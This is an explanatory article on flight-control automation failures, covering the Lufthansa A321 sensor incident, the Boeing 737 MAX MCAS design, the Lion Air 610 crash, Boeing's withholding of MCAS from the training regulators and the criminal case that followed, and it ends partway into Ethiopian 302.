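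At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, this left too few units for normal law. The computers changed to alternate law, which ended the protection and let the captain release the stick. The false intervention had lasted 55 minutes. The crew landed safely at their destination at 09:49.

The captain may have been lucky that pulling fully back was enough. Airbus warned operators that it might not be, and the European aviation regulator EASA took up the warning. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) quotes EASA as saying that in the worst case the nose-down pitch "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full aft position". The likely reason is that alpha max also falls as the Mach number rises. Once it drops below the frozen reading, even a full pull commands a smaller angle of attack than the computers register.

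EASA's emergency directive (2014) took effect on 11 December, five weeks after the flight. It made a new Airbus procedure mandatory, and airlines had to inform their crews before the next flight. Under that procedure, pilots switch off two of the three air data units, which puts the aircraft into alternate law. They don't need to work out which sensors are bad, but they also lose the protection against real stalls. Airbus called the procedure provisional.

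### Frozen sensors before 2014

Angle-of-attack sensors had jammed together before the Lufthansa incident. Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 accident near Perpignan in November 2008 in which the vanes of sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet. Water had entered both sensors during a rinse three days earlier and frozen inside. In 2012 all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 jammed during a climb, and the protection came on when the Mach number increased. According to a US emergency directive reproduced in *US FAA and EASA issue Emergency Airworthiness Directive on Airbus A320 family* (2012), the sensors were a type installed with conic plates. The BFU and the sensor manufacturer examined the three sensors from the Lufthansa aircraft and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

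Airbus's calculated probability of less than one in a billion that two units would be wrong therefore looks far too optimistic. A figure that low is plausible only if the two failures are largely independent, which is not the case when all three sensors have the same design, the same ground crew has washed them, and they fly through the same rain and cold.

A check for readings that fail to change when the aircraft manoeuvres might have rejected both frozen sensors over Spain, because the recorded value stayed the same for about an hour and a half, through a climb, a steep descent and a recovery. A check for implausibly high or low readings would not have caught the fault, since 4.5° is an ordinary angle of attack. A check for oscillation, like the one Airbus added after Qantas 72, would also have missed it, because a frozen vane gives a steady reading.

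## Lion Air 610: how MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly

The Airbus computers compared three angle-of-attack sensors before they acted on a reading. The Boeing 737 MAX has two such sensors, and the original version of MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS trimmed the nose down at least 26 times in six and a half minutes, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before and landed safely.

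### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX is derived from an older 737, with larger engines that Boeing mounted further forward. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the engines and their redesigned housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack and medium Mach numbers, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

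This affected how the control column felt. Normally a pilot who tightens a turn has to pull harder and harder. If the engine housings help lift the nose, each further degree takes less pull, and the pilot can easily raise the nose further than intended. US certification rules do not allow the column to become so light that pilots risk over-controlling the aircraft. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which trims the nose down so that the pilot has to pull harder again. Boeing built MCAS into the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer automatically during manual flight on older 737s.

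### The original control law

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The distance depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Once the angle of attack fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.

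The aircraft has two flight control computers, each of which reads the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side. MCAS runs in only one computer at a time, starting with the left after power-up and then alternating from flight to flight. A faulty left sensor could therefore set off MCAS on one flight but not the next. The aircraft monitored each sensor's electrical circuits and ignored its reading if a circuit failed, but it did not compare the left and right readings before MCAS acted on one of them.

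A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or cut power to the trim motor with either of two cutout switches behind the thrust levers. Pulling back on the column did not stop it. On earlier 737s, pulling the column interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer, so a pilot's natural reaction to a dropping nose also stops the trim. To make the column heavier, MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the interruption while MCAS was active.

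Using the trim switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again. The designers assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral, so each activation would start from the same trim position. But if a sensor always read far too high, the measured angle never fell below the threshold, and MCAS could repeat for as long as the pilot flew by hand with the flaps up.

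### How the activations add up

Every activation moved the stabilizer by a set amount from wherever it happened to be, as the FAA (2020) explained in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Suppose that MCAS moves the stabilizer by its full 2.5 degrees each time, and the pilot trims back 1 degree each time:

| Cycle | Nose-down mistrim after MCAS acts | Mistrim after the pilot trims back 1° |
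| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5° | 1.5° |
| 2 | 4.0° | 3.0° |
| 3 | 5.5° | 4.5° |

MCAS could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, but it had no limit of its own on the total. In general, a pilot who trims back *r* degrees each time is *n*(2.5 − *r*) degrees out of trim after *n* cycles. The error stays at zero if *r* is 2.5, but if *r* is smaller, it grows until the stabilizer reaches the end of its travel. The cockpit trim scale has one unit per degree, and 0 is fully nose-down. Flight 610 began with the stabilizer at 6.6 units, so in this example the fourth activation would have reached the stop.

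The trim switches on the control wheel also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, because they use a low rate when the flaps are up, while MCAS used the high rate. At one point on flight 610, MCAS moved the stabilizer about 1.5 units in 6 seconds, and the captain needed 8 seconds to move it back 1.6 units. At those rates, the three cycles in the table would take less than a minute.

After the accident, investigators tested MCAS activations in Boeing's engineering simulator. Holding the nose up after one activation took a significant pull on the column. After two full activations without trimming back, one participant described the force as "too heavy".

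### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement of the horizontal stabilizer to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, it revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed with its wings level. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones.

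Manufacturers have to classify possible malfunctions by severity, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. A "major" malfunction significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's work. A "hazardous" one may leave the crew too overloaded to do their tasks accurately or completely, and a "catastrophic" one prevents a safe landing. In 2012, Boeing's pilots used a simulator to assess two MCAS malfunctions, one in which MCAS ran to its full authority of 0.6 degrees and one in which it ran for three seconds. Boeing classified both as major.

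Boeing kept that classification when it raised MCAS's authority to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the larger movement at low speed in the simulator and rated it only "minor". Boeing reasoned that high speed was still the worst case, and the limit at high speed had hardly changed. It did not repeat the three-second test at low speed because the stabilizer, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would travel only about 0.8 degrees in that time, a third of the new maximum.

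This reasoning is defensible for a single activation. The pilots in the simulator could counter the malfunction with the elevator alone, even when MCAS had run to its limit and beyond before they reacted. But Boeing assumed that the aircraft was in trim when the malfunction began, which is true for the first activation but not for the second if the pilot has only partly corrected the first. Neither of the malfunctions Boeing classified involved repeated activations.

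The classification also affected how many sensors MCAS needed. US certification guidance does not allow designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, it could hardly have justified making MCAS rely on one vane.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing told the investigators that it had used the same assumptions as for all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions matched guidance in which the FAA told manufacturers to expect immediate action and therefore to treat high control forces as short-lived.

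Boeing had also considered the case where MCAS ran until the pilot responded, and judged it no more severe than the three-second case. This suggests that Boeing expected pilots to respond within a few seconds. On flight 610, the first activation ran for about 10 seconds, and the captain began to trim against it 11 seconds after it started. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticised Boeing's "faulty assumptions about pilot response times" and discussed a 10-second MCAS test scenario that one of Boeing's test pilots had found "catastrophic".

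Boeing's simulator tests made an unintended MCAS activation easier to recognize than it would be in flight. The engineers moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. The test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, with nothing else going wrong. On the real aircraft, a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor also sets off a stall warning and makes the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment had examined how this combination would affect a crew.

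Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, a known malfunction with its own checklist, and would switch off the electric trim. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot touched the trim switch, and started again five seconds later. The speed trim function also turns the trim wheel during manual flight, and investigators found in the simulator that MCAS looked similar and moved the stabilizer at the same rate. A pilot who saw the wheel turning by itself had some reason to think it was normal, particularly since Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

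### A fault the aircraft could not detect

On several flights between 26 and 28 October, when the aircraft was less than three months old, warning flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. Tests later found a broken connection inside the left angle-of-attack sensor, which worked only above about 60 °C. This probably explains the flags, since the aircraft detected that the data were invalid and stopped showing them.

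On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, but its electrical signal was normal, so the aircraft could no longer detect that the sensor was faulty.

The replacement sensor had come from another airline's 737, and Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had repaired it in 2017. KNKT describes how the error could have arisen there. Xtra used a measuring instrument with a switch for relative readings, which the sensor manufacturer's instructions did not mention. Investigators demonstrated that calibrating a sensor with that switch in the wrong position could leave it wrong by 25 degrees, an offset they had chosen arbitrarily. The standard test before return to service would not have caught the error. Comparing the sensor's two electrical pickups would not have revealed it either, because they share a vane and the mistake shifted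 both equally. Searchers never found the sensor from flight 610, so the demonstration shows only how the error could have happened.

The installation check in Denpasar should have caught the error. The engineer didn't have the recommended test equipment, so he used an approved alternative, which consists of turning the vane to three positions and reading the angle from a computer. When investigators tried this method on a sensor with a 33-degree error, the readings were obviously wrong. The engineer had not written down his readings. He gave the investigators photographs, but the ones of the computer were from a different aircraft.

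The pilots' displays should also have shown the message AOA DISAGREE once the two sensors had differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Boeing intended this alert as standard equipment, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not, so the alert did not work on its aircraft. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

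### The flight of 28 October

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta that night with 182 passengers. The captain mentioned in his briefing that the engineer had replaced the sensor. A third pilot, qualified on the 737 MAX, rode in the cockpit's spare seat.

The captain's control column shook from just after take-off until landing. At about 400 feet he noticed the message IAS DISAGREE, which meant that the two airspeed displays differed. He held the nose at 15 degrees and left the thrust unchanged. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about ten seconds, and they trimmed back up. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself.

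The captain then turned off the electric trim by moving the cutout switches to CUTOUT. He later turned it back on to see whether the problem had gone, but it returned almost immediately, so he turned the trim off again. The crew flew the rest of the way to Jakarta turning the trim wheel by hand. They told the NTSB and other investigators that they had worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer.

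After landing, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that controls the feel of the column. He did not report that the column had shaken or that he had used the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta followed the instructions for the reported faults. He flushed the left air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, and found nothing wrong in his tests. He released the aircraft at 02:30. Nobody involved knew MCAS by name, so the captain could not have reported that it had trimmed the nose down, but a report of the shaking column and the runaway trim would have described a much more serious problem than the log entries did.

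### Flight 610

The next crew took off at 06:20. The captain, who was flying, had flu, and the first officer had learned at 4 a.m. that his schedule had changed. They did not discuss the faults in the log in their recorded conversation before departure.

The captain's column started shaking at lift-off. Over the next half minute the crew got a take-off configuration warning, a brake warning light and messages that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return but got no answer. The first officer later told the controller that they had a "flight control problem", although MCAS had not yet acted.

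MCAS first acted at 06:22:33, when the flaps reached the fully retracted position. In about ten seconds the stabilizer moved from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and then trimmed nose-up, but the aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended, so extending them stopped it, though the crew presumably did not know that. Meanwhile, the false angle of attack had corrupted the captain's speed display so badly that the markings for too slow and too fast met, leaving no safe speed between them. At 06:25:13 the flaps started to retract again, with no discussion of this on the cockpit recording. They were fully retracted at 06:25:27, and MCAS resumed in the same second.

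Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain kept interrupting it with the trim switch, usually trimming nose-up for 3 to 7 seconds, and after most of his corrections the stabilizer was back above 5 units. As a result, the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet but never held a constant altitude.

At 06:21:37 the captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer found the right checklist page 3 minutes and 40 seconds later. He read it aloud while the controller gave the crew six new headings in less than four minutes. The checklist dealt with the false speeds but not the trim. The crew also called an engineer from the cabin, though he was not qualified on the 737 MAX.

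At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while. What followed is close to the example of accumulation above:

| MCAS starts | Duration | Stabilizer position afterwards | First officer then trims nose-up for | Recorded pull on his column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 units | 1 s | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 units | 5 s in two inputs | 65 lb (29 kg) |
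| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 units | 2 s | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 units | 2 s | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 06:31:53 | until the recording ends | | | |

In that last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for at least 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. He pulled hard on the control column instead of trimming more. Certification rules allow up to 75 pounds for a brief pull with two hands and 10 pounds for a sustained pull. The first officer said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was asking the controller to keep other traffic away, answered that it was OK. By 06:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and both recorders stopped within the next nine seconds.

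In the published excerpts from the cockpit recording, the captain does not say how much he had been trimming. He may not have realised it himself, because pilots trim away column forces out of habit and he had repeated the same correction about every 15 seconds for five minutes. The first officer had been reading and talking on the radio throughout, so he may have had little idea how much trimming was needed to keep the aircraft level.

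### Design, maintenance and crew

KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. It also noted the missing information in the manuals and training, the faulty replacement sensor, the incomplete report after the previous flight and the crew's failure to identify a runaway stabilizer. According to KNKT, the alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio traffic made the aircraft harder for the crew to control.

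Both pilots' training records were somewhat relevant to the outcome. Examiners had told the captain to improve his teamwork. The first officer's record was worse and included remarks about difficulty flying manually, misunderstanding stall recovery and a tendency to fixate. Both had passed their latest checks, and each had more than 4,000 hours on the 737.

The previous crew had solved the same problem, which is the strongest reason to blame the crew of flight 610. In the investigators' simulator sessions, the aircraft remained controllable as long as the pilots countered each activation with the trim switches, and the runaway stabilizer checklist ended the problem. But even the previous crew needed several activations to notice the uncommanded trim, and they had a third pilot in the cockpit. Investigators who recreated flight 610 found the airspeed checklist hard to complete and the radio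 calls distracting, although they knew what was wrong.

A single angle-of-attack vane could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and survival then depended on a pilot reversing almost all of each nose-down movement, as the captain did 21 times. A sharper first officer might have trimmed more, and a better log entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground, but neither would have changed how MCAS worked.

### The safety board's recommendations

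The NTSB published its seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, after a second 737 MAX had crashed in Ethiopia. It compared the pilots' actions with Boeing's assumptions but did not analyse those actions in detail. It found that the crews of both accident flights and of the 28 October flight had all responded differently from one another, and none as Boeing had assumed.

This problem predated the MAX. The guidance on safety assessments dated from 1988, and in 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification of the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulations needed repair. The safety board's findings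 support the committee's view, since a manufacturer could follow the guidance and never test its assumptions about pilots against a realistic failure.

The board recommended that Boeing reassess every case on the 737 MAX in which it had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time including all the alerts that the same fault could produce. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The board recommended the same for all other airliners certified in the United States, and asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators.

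The board also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop methods for testing such assumptions, and to write those methods into its rules. On these flights, one bad sensor had produced several alerts, but none identified the sensor or indicated that the pilots should deal with the trim first. The board's last two recommendations were to set design standards for diagnostic systems that show crews which action is most urgent, and to require such systems on airliners.

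## How MCAS was left out of manuals and training

Neither Lion Air crew could have looked up MCAS, because in 2016 Boeing had obtained the FAA's permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. Boeing's customers never received a description of MCAS, whereas SAS had overlooked the manufacturer's description of the thrust function involved in flight 751. Most of the evidence on how MCAS was left out comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), in which Boeing admitted a detailed statement of facts.

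### The goal of avoiding simulator training

Before US airlines can fly a new version of an aircraft, one FAA group judges whether it is airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, compares it with the previous version and decides how much extra training pilots of that version need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level B generally means a computer course that a pilot can finish in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally means training in a full-flight simulator. These simulators cost millions of dollars, and pilots can't fly paying passengers while they train in one.

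Boeing made Level B an explicit goal for the 737 MAX. Level B would save airlines that already flew the older 737 a lot on training if they bought the MAX, and give them less reason to switch to Airbus. Boeing's technical pilots, who supplied the evaluation group with information, were largely responsible for getting it. In November 2014 one of them wrote to a colleague that "nothing can jepordize [sic] level b". A month later that colleague, by then the chief technical pilot, wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

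### MCAS as part of the speed trim system

In 2013, according to the House Committee, Boeing deliberately avoided defining MCAS as a new function because doing so would have raised costs, added certification work and possibly required more pilot training. Boeing instead treated it as an extension of the speed trim system on the older 737.

This description of the software was accurate, but it would have misled a pilot because speed trim responds to changes in airspeed, not angle of attack.

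Boeing also dropped a warning light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. A November 2012 design memo included a mock-up of the light. Boeing's John Hamilton later told the committee that the company had removed the light because the existing one for speed trim failures covered the same function.

The light would not have warned either Lion Air crew, because it would have signalled that MCAS had failed to activate, and theirs was activating when it should not have. Its main value would have been to make Boeing explain MCAS in the manual, since pilots who see a light labelled MCAS want to know what it is. Notes from a May 2014 meeting show that Boeing's engineers rated an MCAS failure as "minor" if pilots were alerted to it in the cockpit and "major" if they were not.

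### Where the information stopped

In June 2015 Boeing employees told the evaluation group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Test pilots fly this manoeuvre for certification, but airline pilots should never need it. It was defensible not to train pilots on a function that activated only in this manoeuvre.

Boeing then expanded MCAS so that it could move the stabilizer further and operate over a wider speed range, from about Mach 0.2 to 0.8. That range covers nearly all of the aircraft's flying, including the speeds around take-off and landing. The programme's senior leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

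The committee stressed how close together these two events were, but their timing may not be evidence of a plan. It traced the March request to an email from the chief technical pilot, who did not discover the wider speed range until November, according to facts Boeing later admitted. If that is right, he still believed when he made the request that MCAS was the limited system he had described to the FAA.

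The evaluation group, which believed the same thing, provisionally granted Level B in August 2016. On 15 November the chief technical pilot was flying a 737 MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to his colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them, and that they would have to update the description of speed trim.

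They never told the evaluation group. When one of its officials asked about the simulator flight shortly afterwards, the chief technical pilot did not mention the discovery. A week after the flight, Boeing returned the group's draft training report and proposed deleting MCAS "since it's outside normal operating envelope". The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017. The report the FAA published that July specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Boeing also left MCAS out of its manuals and training materials for airlines.

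| Sender | Recipient | What happened to the news of the wider speed range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's engineers | FAA airworthiness officials | Boeing disclosed it |
| Boeing's engineers | Boeing's technical pilots | The pilots found out from a simulator flight |
| Boeing's technical pilots | FAA evaluation group | The pilots withheld it |
| FAA airworthiness officials | FAA evaluation group | The group learned of it only after the Lion Air crash |
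| FAA evaluation group | Airlines | The training report omitted MCAS |
| Airlines | Pilots | The airlines had nothing to pass on |

Information about MCAS's enlarged authority did not reach the officials who decided on training. The technical pilots' silence was the decisive failure, but two earlier failures made it possible. Boeing had no reliable way to tell its own technical pilots about a major change to the flight controls, and the FAA's two groups had separate staff and reporting lines, so one could know about a change without the other hearing of it.

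The phrase "outside normal operating envelope" would have been a weak reason for the deletion even if the technical pilots had believed it, because it describes only when MCAS should act. Pilots also need to know when a broken sensor could trigger it, and with the redesigned MCAS that could happen during an ordinary climb after take-off.

Other information stayed inside Boeing. In 2015 and 2016, Boeing engineers questioned MCAS's reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor and asked whether pilots could counter repeated activations. One of these engineers was an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf. The engineers did not tell the FAA about their concerns, and no rule specifically required them to. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

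### The AOA DISAGREE alert

A software error had disabled the AOA DISAGREE message on aircraft without the optional angle-of-attack gauge. This message was the only standard alert that would have pointed pilots to the faulty sensor. It was meant to appear when readings differed by more than 10 degrees between the two angle-of-attack sensors for 10 seconds, so it should have appeared during both Lion Air flights.

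A working alert would probably have helped most after the first flight. The captain reported the other messages he saw, so he would presumably have reported this one too, giving the engineer in Jakarta a reason to test the angle-of-attack sensors instead of flushing the air-pressure system. The alert would have been less useful on flight 610, because it would have been one message among several and the crew had no way of knowing that a wrong angle-of-attack reading could move the stabilizer.

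Boeing corrected the display software as part of the changes the FAA required before the aircraft could fly again, and the alert now works whether or not an airline has bought the gauge.

### Do pilots need to know the cause?

Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. If the stabilizer runs nose-down by itself, the pilot has to stop it, and the same cutout switches work whether the cause is MCAS, a short circuit or a stuck switch. Working out the cause first would waste time. A manual that explained every automatic function in detail would also be so long that pilots might miss the parts that matter.

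Pilots can sometimes counter an automatic system without knowing it exists or identifying what has failed. The crew of 28 October had never heard of MCAS and still saved the aircraft with the cutout switches. Following SAS's checklist for engine surging would have stopped the thrust function that the pilots of flight 751 didn't know about. After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus chose a procedure that does not require pilots to identify the faulty sensors.

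But treating the symptom works only if pilots recognise it, and a false MCAS activation did not look much like the runaway stabilizer described in the checklist. A runaway stabilizer keeps moving, but MCAS paused whenever the captain of flight 610 trimmed against it, so his natural response interrupted the movement that would have indicated a runaway. The 28 October crew did identify the problem, but the House Committee credits the third pilot in the cockpit, who was not busy flying.

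Pilots who knew about MCAS could also have predicted what it would do. If the crew of flight 610 had known that MCAS works only with the flaps up, they could have left the flaps extended and returned to Jakarta. When the captain handed over control, he could have warned the first officer that the nose would drop again within seconds.

Before it enlarged MCAS, Boeing had some evidence that a slow response could be fatal. In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot who responded after 10 seconds found the activation "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The committee describes the 10 seconds as the time he needed to respond, but Boeing's hazard assessment called the test a "slow reaction time scenario", so the engineers may have set the delay deliberately. If so, the result shows how dangerous such a delay would be but not how likely. Boeing did not share the result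 with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

The argument for teaching pilots only the symptom depended on their recognising it quickly, which Boeing had never tested under realistic conditions. But knowing more would not have guaranteed survival. An emergency directive gave pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer in November 2018, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew still lost control four months later. The FAA eventually concluded that safety after a stabilizer failure must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out a procedure.

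### What pilots now learn

Pilots can no longer qualify for the 737 MAX with a computer course alone. They must first train in a full-flight simulator, where they see MCAS activate near a stall, turn the trim wheel by hand to counter a runaway stabilizer, and handle a false high angle-of-attack reading at take-off. The last exercise is the most relevant to the Lion Air scenario because it presents the resulting alerts together.

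Boeing also revised or added eight procedures for abnormal situations. According to the FAA, the new procedures and training are meant to help pilots recognise erroneous stabilizer movement and the effects of a failed angle-of-attack sensor, the likely cause of such movement.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's evaluation group. The charge concerned what Boeing told the officials responsible for training, not the decision to rely on one sensor. The department agreed the same day to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, equal to what it had saved on simulator training by deceiving the group, plus $500 million to the victims' families and $1.77 billion to airlines. Prosecutors charged the former chief technical pilot separately, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

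In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, the judge in Boeing's case, ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the families. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that prevented both crashes. This is plausible but hard to prove. The evaluation group might well have required simulator sessions, but those sessions might have shown MCAS activating without the other alerts that pilots faced in the crashes.

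In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, for reasons unrelated to MCAS. Boeing had not done enough to prevent fraud in its manufacturing records, where employees had sometimes signed off on work that nobody had completed. Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December.

The department then agreed in May 2025 to drop the charge. In return, Boeing promised to pay another $243.6 million penalty, provide $444.5 million for the families and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. It also accepted that the facts amounted to a crime, but it has not been convicted of it. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

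O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", as Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports. Some of the families appealed. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 others supported the deal.

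A federal appeals court ruled against the families on 31 March 2026. It refused a rehearing on 22 May and issued its mandate, the order that puts the ruling into effect, on 18 June, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that a law firm representing 93 clients has since announced the start of payments from the new fund. Divided equally, the fund comes to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 people killed. The 2025 agreement runs until at least May 2027 unless the department ends it early. If Boeing breaks its terms, prosecutors can charge the company again over MCAS.

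## Ethiopian 302 and China Airlines 140: overrides that did not restore control

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give 737 MAX pilots a procedure for stopping unwanted nose-down trim. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took the main step in that procedure by switching off the electric trim. MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer, which was still far out of position, but the pilots could not move it back by hand. After two and a half minutes they switched the electric trim on again. MCAS resumed, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

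### The controls that could oppose MCAS

A 737 MAX pilot had four controls to use against a false MCAS activation:

| Control | What it did | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control column | Pulling it raised the nose with the elevator | MCAS kept trimming, so the pilot had to pull harder and harder |
| Trim switches on the control wheel | Stopped MCAS and moved the stabilizer back | MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot let go |
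| Cutout switches behind the thrust levers | Cut the power to the trim motor | The stabilizer stayed where it was, and the trim switches stopped working too |
| Trim wheels beside the pilots' knees | Moved the stabilizer through cables, without electricity | Turning them was slow, and at high speed they could be too heavy to turn |

Pulling the column did not stop MCAS, because it bypassed the switch that lets a pull interrupt nose-down trim on the older 737.

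Boeing had also rewired the cutout switches. On the older 737, one disconnects the trim switches on the control wheel and the other disconnects the automatic trim, so a pilot can turn off the automatic trim and still use the motor. On the MAX, Boeing relabelled the two switches "primary" and "backup", and either one cuts off both kinds of electric trim. A MAX crew therefore could not turn off MCAS and then use the motor to undo what MCAS had done. The change made no difference to pilots who followed the runaway stabilizer checklist, which told them to move both switches on either model.

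### The November 2018 directive

The FAA made a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash, and issued an emergency directive two days later. It regarded the directive as an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the flight control software. Until the new software was ready, the main safeguard against another false activation of MCAS was the pilots' response.

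The directive added a revised runaway stabilizer procedure to the flight manual. It listed the symptoms of a wrong angle-of-attack reading, including a shaking column on one side, disagreeing speed displays and an autopilot that would not engage. Pilots were to disengage the autopilot and control the aircraft with the column and the electric trim. If the stabilizer kept running, they were to move both cutout switches to CUTOUT, leave them there for the rest of the flight and trim by hand. According to a note, pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches.

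Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin the day before the directive. It accurately described how the nose-down trim would keep returning after each correction, and SKYbrary reproduces the text.

Neither document named MCAS. The note about electric trim presented its use before cutting power to the trim motor as optional, although the trim wheel might be unusable if pilots skipped this step. Neither document warned that the wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up. The bulletin also said the problem could occur only in manual flight. That was true of the runaway trim, but it might encourage a crew to engage the autopilot, which the directive told them to disengage.

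### Six minutes from Addis Ababa

The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The final report by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), documents the flight well. Its times are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

The aircraft, less than four months old, took off at about 05:38:40 with the stabilizer at 5.6 units. Within seconds, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The captain's column began to shake, and his speed and altitude displays read too low.

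An airliner in a normal climb cannot have an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, so even a crude plausibility check could have rejected the reading. The unit that processed it checked the electrical signal and whether the angle was within the vane's mechanical stops, and the reading evidently passed both checks. The unit also received information that the vane's heater had lost power, but it only stored a fault code and kept supplying the angle as valid.

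The captain's third attempt to engage the autopilot succeeded at 05:39:23, about 1,000 feet above the ground. This kept MCAS inactive for the moment, but the autopilot was using data corrupted by the same sensor. The data put the minimum safe speed above the speed the crew had selected, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected after about half a minute, with the aircraft descending, the flaps retracting and the stabilizer at 4.6 units.

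| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 units |
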